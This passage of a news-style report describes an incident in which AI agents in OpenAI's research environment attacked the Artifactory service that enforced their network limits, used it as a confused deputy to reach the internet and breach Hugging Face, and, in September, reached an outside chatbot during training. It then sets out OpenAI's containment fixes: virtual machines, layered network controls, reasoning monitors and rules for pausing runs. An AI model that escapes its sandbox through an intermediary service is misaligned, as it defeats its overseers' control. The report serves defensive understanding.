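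OpenAI's response to the July 19 alert went much further. It stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research containers altogether and at first cut off all their outbound connections. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since begun to rebuild the environment on the assumption that any one part may fail:

- Code from high-risk runs has to execute inside virtual machines, not just containers.
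- Those runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. Some may use a store of saved web pages.
- Two separate layers of network controls apply to each run, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits.
- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the environment to look for gaps.

The second of these changes addresses the confused deputy most directly. OpenAI had previously controlled where a container could connect, but had not adequately controlled where the services it could reach would connect on its behalf. The limit now has to cover every connection along the path. The independent layers matter because the agents had attacked Artifactory, the same service that enforced the restriction.

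OpenAI has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

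That estimate was made in hindsight, but the rule about pausing may be the most valuable part. The monitoring worked in June. An alert went off and staff traced it to the right agents, but they then judged that the test could go on. Under the new rule, a run can no longer continue just because nobody is sure that something is wrong.

To change the models themselves, OpenAI is adding rewards that discourage unsafe behavior throughout training and setting thresholds at which it will intervene in a run. It also tries to repair broken tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Agents will therefore still encounter impossible tasks. Giving agents a reliable way to stop when they can't complete a task might help, as it did in Anthropic's replays.

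These measures were still incomplete in late September, when another agent reached an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI paused the training this time, though it had let the test continue in June.
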